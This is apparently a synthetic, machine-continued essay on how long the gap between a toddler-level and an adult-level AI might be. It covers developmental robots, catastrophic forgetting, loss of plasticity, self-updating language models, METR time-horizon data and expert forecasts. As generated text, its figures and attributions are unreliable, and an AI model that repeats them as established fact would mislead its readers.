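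Others name a single missing ingredient, such as memory, self-play or continual learning. Benson-Tilsen warns that a technique can share the ingredient's name and still be a feeble version of it. AlphaZero learned by self-play, and in a sense children do too, but a child's play is much richer than games against a copy of herself. Achieving AlphaZero's kind of self-play therefore doesn't mean that researchers are close to achieving a child's.

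### How quickly ideas come

For premise 4, Benson-Tilsen relies mainly on the history of ideas. He thinks most people never have the required kind of insight, a lucky few have one, and only the greatest thinkers have several. These insights probably take long struggle and deep familiarity with a problem, so giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many insights.

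Demski asks why the missing ideas should belong to that category. In his experience, a programmer can make a typical algorithm ten or a hundred times faster with a few improvements. AI researchers can also test an idea quickly, which philosophers and many scientists can't. He thinks turning ideas into working programs has been the field's main delay. A professor's plan for a mind-like system may take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI tools reduced that to a few weeks, people could try every neglected plan and learn from the results.

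How much this would help depends on how much of the research time building and testing now take. If they take 90%, doing them instantly would make research ten times as fast. If they take half, it would make research only twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before to think of things to build. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about computer programs. If one part takes half the running time, making that part fifty times faster nearly doubles the program's speed, and improving it further achieves almost nothing.

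A little direct evidence comes from METR, which collected records of progress on seven problems where people look for more efficient methods, including image recognition, file compression, chess and matrix multiplication. By August 2026, progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them, although language models had contributed to the records for two. AI tools had therefore not visibly sped up this kind of discovery, which mildly supports Benson-Tilsen. But the records measure improvements on fixed problems and don't measure how often someone has a new idea about learning, and progress can be fast without accelerating.

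AI may also keep progressing without that progress supporting a forecast for any particular method. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and predicts a horse-drawn carriage that can move a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only through several inventions that had nothing to do with horses. Demski broadly agreed with the history, but not with what it implied for AI. By the end of the dialogue, he had lowered his estimate for superhuman AI by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

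### The dilemma

It's hard to find a meaning of "toddler-level" that puts a toddler-level machine and a machine that can grow on the same path. People seem to assume they are on the same path when they say that the first is near and the second is much further away.

If an AI "at the level of a two-year-old" means one that can learn as a toddler does, then it already has the capacity to grow, and needs only experience and time to grow up. This is especially clear if Benson-Tilsen is right about children, because an artificial two-year-old would then have nearly all of human intelligence, and building it would be almost the whole achievement.

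If "the level of a two-year-old" means toddler-level performance, the capacity to grow may be much further away, but a machine that performs like a toddler is hardly a milestone toward it. A machine that can grow may also be much further away than a good chess program was, and nobody would measure the remaining distance from the chess program.

The same problem affects forecasts based on computation. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post, discusses a milestone from the AI researcher Ryan Carey, the point at which a project uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 18 years. AI systems could then be expected to match an 18-year-old if their algorithms worked as well as a brain's, which assumes that they already have the whole learning rule. With such algorithms, reaching an adult's level would take nine times as much computation as reaching a two-year-old's, a gap far smaller than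 the uncertainty about how fast the brain computes. Without them, having enough computation for either level is no reason to expect an AI to reach it.

### Whether there is a middle case

A machine could have a toddler's full range of abilities, including picking up new words from week to week, and still stall far short of adulthood. The dilemma overlooks this possibility because it assumes that a system either can grow up or can't learn in any way that matters. Such a machine would make both claims true and worth stating. System A at age three is an example, since it has learned exactly as much as B over the past year but will soon almost stop learning.

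The middle case is possible in principle, and young apes are arguably a natural example. But a machine of this kind may not be far from one that could grow up. If Case was right, a copy of a child's brain that never matured would stall, but engineers might fix that by giving it more working memory, without any new idea about learning. The gap would be large only if the cause of the stall was hard to find or change.

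Language models are a different kind of middle case. They have a rule for changing their state, but the changes last only as long as a conversation. Demski expects models to handle increasingly long conversations and to do more of their thinking step by step. A conversation that lasted for years might begin to look like development if what the model learned early made later learning easier.

A third possibility is that each machine helps to build the next, though no single machine grows. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes a scenario in which language models can take over the research that improves language models, even though they are not generally intelligent and no amount of work on them would make them so. The whole sequence of models would then develop, together with the computers and programs that produce them. Whether this sequence is more like A or B depends on whether the models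 can find ideas outside the methods they started with. If they can't, the sequence will improve for a while and then stop, possibly at a very high level.

To recognise a middle case, an examiner would have to measure how the amount of experience a system needs to learn a new skill changes. She could teach it a series of unfamiliar skills of similar difficulty and record how much experience each one took. System B needs less experience for each new skill than for the one before, while system A needs more.

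## Attempts to build machines that keep developing

For more than thirty years, researchers have been trying to build machines that keep developing. Some have raised robots a little as one would raise an infant, and others have tried to keep a single network learning for as long as possible. AI companies have mostly replaced each model with a better one, so a line of models might grow up even if no single model does.

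### Robots raised like infants

In 1993 Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed a humanoid robot called Cog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They thought a machine would need a humanlike body and long experience with people to reach human-level intelligence. Cog had cameras for eyes, two arms and no legs. Its builders wanted it to discover how its movements changed what it sensed, and hoped people would teach it much as they teach a baby.

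Cog learned a few things that babies learn in their first year. It learned by trial and error to point its arm at things it saw. In 2003 Giorgio Metta and Paul Fitzpatrick described how it could poke an unfamiliar object and use the object's movement to tell it apart from the background. Work on Cog had stopped by then, and the robot is now in MIT's museum. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had objected that the group should have simulated Cog, because he saw robotics as a software problem. He was partly right, because a better body would hardly have helped without a learning program that could make more use of it.

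Metta went on to help design iCub, a robot about a metre tall with 53 motors, for a European project that began in 2004. The designers published its design, and laboratories in many countries have used iCub to test ideas about how children learn. In 2012 Caroline Lyon and colleagues had an iCub learn words by babbling. It began with random syllables, and each time a person said a syllable, the program made the robot more likely to say it. When the robot happened to produce a real word and the person praised it, the program stored the word. After a few minutes of conversation the robot produced some recognisable words, but the program didn't link them to meanings.

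Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues worked on giving robots something like a child's curiosity. Their program made a robot seek *learning progress*, the rate at which its predictions were improving. A robot that always sought what it predicted worst would watch a flickering screen forever. Suppose a robot's error in predicting what happens when it hits a toy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while its error about the flicker stays at 0.9 and its error about its own head movements stays at 0.01. The robot will keep hitting the toy, because it can't learn to predict the flicker and can already predict its head movements.

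In 2007 they reported putting a robot dog running this program on a baby's play mat. At first it moved more or less at random. Then it concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, and eventually it learned which toy it could bite, which it could hit, and that another robot would answer its calls. Nobody had programmed this order. But the robot had only a few built-in movements and a few things to try them on, so it was bound to run out of things to learn.

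Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, reviewed decades of such work and judged that these systems had not surpassed children younger than toddlers. They say that ITALK, a European project to teach language to robots, stopped at a stage comparable to about age two. However, it reached that stage in only one area of development, and no robot had reached it in every area.

The robots still had to learn to communicate without words, to talk, and to read and write. Children point at a banana before they can ask for one, and check whether a parent has noticed. A robot that can't communicate has to find out nearly everything for itself, because it can't learn from people. Stefik and Price think the experiments were partly to blame. ITALK's robots played alone, so they had nobody to point things out to. Stefik and Price suggest a kind of nursery where several robots could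 play with each other and with people, but acknowledge that it would be expensive.

Since then, developers have largely bypassed the gaps in talking and reading by starting with a model that has already learned language from text, as Physical Intelligence did with its household robots. These systems can follow instructions that no earlier developmental robot could, but their language came from people's writing, so they don't show that a robot could acquire language by growing up. Stefik and Price would also expect such systems to make strange mistakes, because they didn't learn word meanings from their own experience. Pointing and gaze are harder to learn from text, since people rarely write down where they are looking.

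### How networks forget

A robot that learned for years would need to learn new things without forgetting old ones. This is called continual learning, and ordinary neural networks are bad at it. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, such as 3 + 1, and then on sums that add two. It quickly began to get the earlier sums wrong. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

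A network with just two parameters, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show how it happens. The network multiplies each input by its parameter and adds the results:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

1. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 4. Training ends with both parameters at 2.
2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 1. The network answers 2.
3. Training on task B lowers w₁ to 1. It leaves w₂ alone, because the second input is 0 and so w₂ didn't contribute to the error.
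4. On task A, the network now answers 1 + 2 = 3, which is wrong.

The network could have solved both tasks with w₁ set to 1 and w₂ set to 3. It forgot task A because the training on task B didn't take task A into account.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This often works well, but developers have to keep the old data and spend computation on it again.

### Losing the ability to learn

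*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that standard networks also become worse at learning new things. This *loss of plasticity* makes forgetting more serious, because a network may be unable to relearn what it has lost. It is also a separate problem, because it can affect a network even when what it forgets doesn't matter. Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", is one of the researchers.

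In their main experiment, the researchers used photographs of 1,000 kinds of thing to create a long series of tasks, each with a different pair to tell apart. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 photographs, going through them 250 times, and then had to sort 200 new ones. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, and the researchers tested the network only on the current pair, so a lasting fall in its scores would mean it was learning less well.

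The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, the simplest kind, with no layers between its input and its answer. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports accuracy falling from 89% to 77%, where guessing would score 50%.

When the researchers looked inside such networks, they found that many of the units (rough equivalents of neurons) had stopped responding. A common kind of unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If the total becomes negative for every picture, the unit always outputs zero. Slight changes to its incoming connections then don't affect the network's error, so training leaves those connections alone and the unit keeps outputting zero. Other units had become too similar to each other to be much use.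 The network's random starting values had made its units varied, and training gradually reduced that variety.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps restoring some of that variety. Their program estimates each unit's usefulness from the size of its output and the strength of its outgoing connections. Every so often, it picks the least useful unit, gives its incoming connections new random values and sets its outgoing ones to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb the rest of the network. It then protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

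| Task | Standard training | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a new pair of things, 2,000 times in a row | Fell to about the level of a linear network | No lasting decline |
| Learn five more kinds of picture at a time, up to 100 | Fell behind a freshly trained network after 40 kinds; 5% less accurate at 100 | No loss compared with a fresh network |
| Walk as a simulated ant for 50 million steps | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed; failed every attempt after 20 million | Improved throughout |
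| The same, but the floor's friction changes every 2 million steps | Did well until the first change, then got worse and worse | Adapted after each change, with little or no loss |

For the two walking tasks, the researchers combined their method with a slight penalty on large parameters. With the pairs of photographs, such a penalty alone kept a network improving over at least 5,000 tasks.

Dohare and colleagues also tested whether bigger networks avoid the problem. They trained networks to read handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, and changed the scrambling for every task. Networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less of their ability to learn than networks with 100, but still lost some within 150 tasks. This slightly supports premise G3 of the growth argument, because extra computation didn't fully solve the problem. But the change that did solve it was simple and required little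 computation, which counts against the idea that whatever is missing must be deep and take a long time to find.

These networks were small. The researchers say a similar study of large language models would have been impossible because a single training run costs millions of dollars. The picture tasks were also largely unrelated. A network only had to learn the 2,000th pair as well as the first to count as plastic, whereas a child's earlier learning makes later learning possible. The network that improved over 5,000 tasks is modest evidence that learning can build up, but telling pictures apart is a single kind of ability.

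### Language models that update themselves

Companies usually avoid both problems by fixing a language model's parameters before release. Dohare and colleagues note that continuing to train a network on new data rarely works well, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. To add a lot of new data, developers usually discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together.

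Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to have a model update itself. They compare it to a student who learns better from her own notes than from the textbook. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A program trains a copy of the model on that list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.
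4. The program uses the lists that raised the copy's score most to train the original model to write better ones.

At first, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%, and adding its own notes to the training raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing notes, the model scored 47.0%, slightly more than when it was trained on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

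The researchers then gave the model one passage after another and kept every change. It gradually forgot the earlier passages, though it didn't collapse. People also supplied the passages, questions and correct answers, so the model could improve its notes but not choose what to study.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, makes clear another limitation of both studies. The model can choose only its training data and a few settings, and a fixed procedure makes the changes, although in principle a model could change itself by writing any program. In the formula sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ), the model has some control over its experience x but can't rewrite the rule U.

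In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to make the rule more flexible. They compared current language models to people with the kind of amnesia Henry Molaison had. In a standard language model, one part adapts to every new word and most of the rest never changes after training. Brains work on many timescales between these extremes.

Behrouz and colleagues' design, called Hope, has a series of memories that update at different speeds. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon forget, though the model may recover part of what they lose from slower ones, which keep information longer. Another component computes some of the quantities that control its own updates, such as the size of each change. Hope can therefore adjust how it learns as it goes, within a form that its designers chose.

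The researchers tested Hope on sorting text into categories that arrived in batches, such as working out what a bank's customers wanted, and it was more accurate than the other methods they compared. This is encouraging, but the researchers present their designs as proofs of concept, and learning more categories of text is a long way from sixteen years of growth.

### Agents that set their own tasks

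Toddlers find things to do without being given a task. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that chose its own tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. GPT-4 suggested a task slightly harder than those the agent had managed, then wrote a program to carry it out. If the program worked, Voyager saved it, and later programs could use it.

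After 160 rounds, Voyager had obtained 63 kinds of item, about three times as many as earlier agents. Its progress tended to level off when the researchers removed its library of saved programs, so it was building on what it had learned. But GPT-4's parameters never changed, and its training data from the internet already included a great deal about Minecraft.

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team went further in *SIMA 2* (2025) by training the agent itself. SIMA 2 is a version of the company's Gemini model that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, then by practising tasks that a program could check. In the games used for training, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced players, though it was weaker at combat and gathering resources.

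SIMA 2 can also practise in a new world without human demonstrations. The world can be an unfamiliar game or a realistic scene that another system, Genie 3, generates from a short description. One model suggests a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another model scores the attempt. SIMA 2 then trains further on these attempts and scores. The SIMA Team says this lets it learn new skills by itself, and calls the process *open-ended*.

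That may be too strong. If the models that set and score the tasks stay the same, the agent can improve only until it can do every task they can set and score. It would then level off, like System A. Its ceiling might still be very high, because Gemini's training data describes far more activities than any toddler has tried. Oudeyer's robot dog had the opposite limitation, since it could measure its own progress but had very little to learn. To show that SIMA 2's learning is open-ended, researchers would have to run it for months and find that it needed less and less practice for each new kind of skill.

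### Growth by replacement

Most recent progress in AI has instead come from developers training a new model, or training an old one further, and releasing the result in place of its predecessor.

METR's measurements are the best-known record of this progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

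chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
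| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method that March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May.

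In METR's January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time, including Anthropic's, are closer to four months. Growth showed no sign of levelling off, but by May 2026 METR had almost run out of tasks that could measure it. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so this series can't show how far models have progressed beyond that point.

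The series also measures only one kind of growth. The tasks have clear goals, and none involves finding a shoe or making friends. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The horizon doesn't measure how quickly a model learns either, because each model already has its skills when it is tested.

It's harder to measure how much of this progress comes from the models themselves, and most of the figures are self-reported. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

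OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

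Some independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that agents able to write most of the code for a research project are still some way from being able to do the research itself.

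### Whether a line of models is one system growing up

A new model inherits a good deal from the last one. Developers reuse much of the same code and data, and often train the new model partly on text that older models generated. Sometimes they start from the old model's parameters, and then it is largely a matter of naming whether the result is a new model or the old one after more learning. A child's brain also changes so much between the ages of two and twenty that it would be odd to require a machine to stay the same as it develops.

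But inheritance isn't enough for growing up. Foxes inherit genes from earlier foxes and the species changes over time, yet nobody would say the species is growing up. Unlike a child, who learns from what happens to her, a released model usually learns nothing lasting from its work. Its successor benefits only if the developers notice what went wrong, collect suitable data and pay for more training.

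*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses AlphaStar to show why this matters. The program reached the top league in StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play. That is over 2,500 times as much practice as a professional would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to about 23 years. Some of the best players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because they met it repeatedly and learned to beat it. On this view, the human's ability to adapt would be an advantage over a hundred games spread across a month, though a short match favours the program.

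DeepMind could have responded by training a new version on the games that AlphaStar lost, so that opponents faced a program that had, in effect, learned from its defeats. If developers can replace a model faster than its surroundings change, the people who deal with it may not notice much difference between replacement and learning. Replacement works well for a popular game, where every match leaves a record. It would work badly for a robot that has to learn where one family keeps its saucepans, because no company would train a new model for each kitchen.

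The post also argues that replacement can't continue for long. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a serious objection to relying on computation alone, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The post also claims that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, which is no longer true given the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

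The difference doesn't matter to a forecaster who wants to know when some machine will be able to do a particular job. She can track successive models and ignore how each one came about. Even if Conclusion G is true of every model, later ones could still reach an adult's abilities on schedule. But that record won't help her much in predicting what one machine will be able to do after five years in a home or an office, because she needs to know how that machine learns.

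She also needs the distinction to predict what would happen if the developers stopped. A two-year-old who is looked after keeps learning, but today's line of models would stop improving if the people who design and train them stopped working. That would change if models took over the research that improves them. We could then reasonably say that the whole line was growing, although each model in it stayed the same. According to the companies, people were still supervising the work and setting its priorities in September 2026.

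## How long after a toddler-level system an adult-level one would come

Forecasters can estimate the interval between a toddler-level machine and one that can grow up even if they disagree about when each will arrive. The estimate is a year or two if developers need only more computation, and anywhere from a few years to most of a century if they need new ideas.

### If computation is all that is missing

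Suppose a machine reaches a two-year-old's level after two years' worth of experience, and would reach a twenty-year-old's level after twenty years' worth. The longer training run takes ten times as much computation. If the computation in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the gap in years is

gap = ln 10 / ln g

With fivefold growth, roughly the pace of recent years, this is 2.30 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years.

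The brain's computing rate, which makes the two-year budget so uncertain, doesn't affect the gap between the toddler-level and adult-level machines. If the true rate is 100 times the central estimate, both arrive 2.9 years later. Cotra's thousandfold allowance for inefficient machines doesn't affect the gap either, as long as machines are equally inefficient at both stages.

The growth rate and the size of the network matter much more. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a language model improves most for a given amount of computation when its parameters and training data increase in roughly equal proportion. If an adult-level machine needed ten times the parameters as well as ten times the data, training it would take 100 times the computation under the 6 × N × D rule, instead of 10, and the gap would double.

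| Yearly growth | Gap if the adult run is 10 times as big | Gap if it is 100 times as big |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold (computation and better methods combined) | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 10% a year | 24 years | 48 years |

Fivefold annual growth can't last. If the price of computation stayed the same, a run that cost $1 billion this year would cost over $3 trillion in five years. Once companies reach the limit of what they can spend, growth will fall towards the rate at which chips get cheaper and methods improve. But the gap between a toddler-level system and an adult-level one becomes very long only if growth nearly stops.

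The gap could also be shorter than in the table, which assumes that the toddler run used all the computation the developers could get. If it used less, they could keep training. At AlphaStar's speed, two years of a brain's computation take about nine days, so twenty years would take three months. But a robot that had to gather its experience at a child's pace would need another eighteen years, even with extra chips.

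So people who think enough computation will produce a toddler-level system should expect an adult-level one soon afterwards, and they have to explain why neither has appeared. With Cotra's allowance, the total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for two years and 6 × 10²⁶ for twenty. Grok 4 is estimated to have used 5 × 10²⁶, well above the two-year total and close to the twenty-year one. If the two original claims are both true, something other than computation must limit a machine's progress after it reaches a two-year-old's level. That could be experience that nobody can speed up, but most people who make the growth argument think the obstacle is missing ideas.

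### If ideas are missing

Forecasters have modelled the arrival of ideas, though for AGI in general. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a model in which progress depends on accumulating fundamental insights, and extra computing power alone isn't enough. Tom Davidson's model treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, each with a small chance of success. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, according to Epoch AI. Forecasts vary widely with the choice of model. In Epoch AI's comparison, Cotra's computation-based forecast has a median of 2052, while Davidson's has a median later than 2100.

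The Erlang distribution, which describes the wait for k ideas that arrive at an average rate of λ a year, can also estimate the time between a toddler-level machine and an adult-level one. Here k is the number of ideas still needed to reach adult level. The estimate assumes that nobody finds any of these ideas before the toddler-level machine arrives, and that developers can use each idea as soon as someone has it.

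The chance that the gap is no longer than t years is then

P(gap ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The term after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k ideas have been found by then. Nobody has measured k or λ, so the table compares an optimistic guess with a pessimistic one.

| | Two ideas missing, one every 3 years | Five ideas missing, one every 10 years |
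|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 6 years | 50 years |
| Even chance that the gap is shorter than | 5 years | 47 years |
| Range with an 80% chance | 1.6 to 12 years | 24 to 80 years |
| Chance of 1.4 years or less | 8% | about 1 in 2 million |

A forecaster who thought the two guesses equally likely would have a median of about 16 years. That median would be misleading, because she would give a gap of 12 to 24 years only a 9% chance, and the rest of her probability would be on shorter or longer gaps. Looking for evidence about how many ideas are missing would be more useful than arguing about the median.

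The estimated gap is probably too long because it assumes that nobody finds any of the ideas early. If the toddler-level machine takes twenty years to arrive, researchers will on average have found two of the five ideas by then, and the average gap falls from 50 years to about 30. The growth argument is therefore strongest if toddler-level machines come very soon.

### Alexander's slow and moderate paths

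In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Scott Alexander described several paths from animal to superhuman intelligence. For the slow one, he imagined a scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the least intelligent people at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200. If machines matched chimpanzees in 2035 and gained two points a year, they would reach the level of the least intelligent people in 2050, average people in 2070 and Einstein in 2120.

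He then argued that this scale is wrong. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to people, and Einstein was just a lucky variation on the ordinary human brain. On a scale that reflects this, people occupy only 90 to 100. Machines that progress at the same steady rate still reach the bottom of that range in 2050, but they match average people in 2054 and Einstein in 2055.

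His "moderate" path, which has machines reaching a young child's level in 2047, is the history of computer Go with fifty years added to each date. In 1997 the best Go program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As of September 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a head start, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. So on this path machines take more than eighteen years to get from a child's level to just below a smart adult's, and then pass Einstein within months. It's a coincidence that children also take about eighteen years to grow up.

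Alexander had second thoughts a year later. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he discussed data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which showed that programs usually take decades to get from poor human performance to the best. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman play at about 49 years, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts it at more than 30. But image recognition programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

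Chess is hard to reconcile with the 1.4-year figure, because chess programs relied on brute force more than almost any others. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about 24-million-fold in those 49 years, and programmers improved the software as well. cnq7, a commenter on Alexander's post, suggests that so much was needed because early programs examined every possible sequence of moves up to a certain length. Looking one move further ahead multiplied the number of sequences, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady improvement in play.

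The gap is therefore short only if the machine learns about as much from each extra year of experience as a person does. A machine that learned less and less from each year might need a million times the toddler-level system's computation to match an adult. If available computation grew fivefold a year, reaching that amount would take about 8.6 years.

### Byrnes on a sudden rise

Steven Byrnes, who defended the lifetime anchor, expects the interval to be very short for a machine that learns as a brain does. He expects such a machine to run the brain's own learning algorithm, which has not been discovered but which he thinks is fairly simple. He doubts that language models will ever reach adult level. Once a machine running the brain's algorithm does anything that clearly looks like progress towards AGI, he expects it to far surpass people within two years, and possibly immediately. He guesses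 that getting from that first progress to far beyond people will take up to thirty person-years of research.

Byrnes reasons that a brain-like learner has to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go, while language models get a head start by imitating human writing. Getting such a learner to talk and do useful intellectual work is therefore most of the work. By then, its developers have solved the problems that might have stopped it, and they can make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

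He expects a full training run, from a random start to an adult's level, to take perhaps a couple of weeks. If the run went at an even pace, the machine would reach a two-year-old's level on the second day, and the developers might not test it then.

One objection is that progress would be more gradual, because developers would use size, speed and copying earlier to make up for whatever the machine still did badly. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires some ingredient that is slow to improve. That ingredient would have to let the machine do impressive things and then hold it back through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

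A chimpanzee's cortex is built on much the same plan as a person's, but chimpanzees can learn far less. If this is mostly because their brains are smaller, developers can fix the equivalent problem in an AI with more computation, and Byrnes is right to expect a fast rise. If it has more to do with the drive to learn from others, developers may have to discover what that drive consists of, which could take years.

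Byrnes's view almost reverses the two original claims. He thinks a machine that learns like a toddler may be a long way off, because nobody has the algorithm yet, but that an adult-level one would follow it almost immediately.

### A brilliant beginner

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, also expects a new kind of learner. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a human is not an AGI, because people start out without most of the knowledge they need and learn as they go. He imagines building something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but is eager to learn. The developers would then send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job by trial and error.

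He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He expected the methods companies were then using to keep improving for a while and then "peter out". He thought the field was short of ideas, and that testing a good one didn't take the biggest computers. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original paper on transformers, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

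Sutskever grants that evolution may have helped people a lot with seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better general way of learning, which machines could have too. He wouldn't describe his own ideas about it, so outsiders have little to check, and his company depends on those ideas being right.

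On this picture the system starts at fifteen, so it has already covered much of the range from two to twenty when it leaves the laboratory. How long the rest takes depends on what counts as adult-level, a point the philosopher Toby Ord made in a July interview with Rob Wiblin (2026). He compared a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would get any entry-level job but whom nobody would put in charge of Apple. He thought the system might need another six months to twenty years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

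Both interviews included the idea that thousands of copies of one system could work in different jobs and pool what they learned, a shortcut that people don't have. The system might then gather a thousand years' experience in a year. But Ord pointed out that no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet, and that some skills, such as running a company through a recession, may depend on having lived through several.

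### What "sooner than expected" is measured against

Claiming that a toddler-level machine will come sooner than most people expect requires knowing what they expect. The closest thing to a poll on child-level AI is in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), which reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The survey covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as an American third-grader (aged eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing people altogether.

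The participants agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other three milestones, but they disagreed on the order of those three. This was surprising because, according to a comment quoted in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, human development would lead one to expect Nobel-level science to take much longer than ordinary conversation. Yet some participants expected the science first. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that they thought a machine in a Turing test would have to hide its strengths and fake human failings, which a machine doing science wouldn't need to do. Another participant anticipated language models well in saying that progress in language processing might let an AI pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

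The researchers also asked how much difference $100 billion a year in funding would make. The extra money moved most dates by only a few years, because many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Those participants underestimated the effect of money, at least for language models.

Later surveys covered only adult abilities or something beyond them. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts about machines that could do most jobs, and AI Impacts reports the results in *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, published newer results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).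 The forecasting site Metaculus keeps a running forecast in its list of questions on AGI (July 2026).

| When asked | Who | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups of AI experts | Doing most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | "Advanced AI" | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Doing every task better than people | 2047 |
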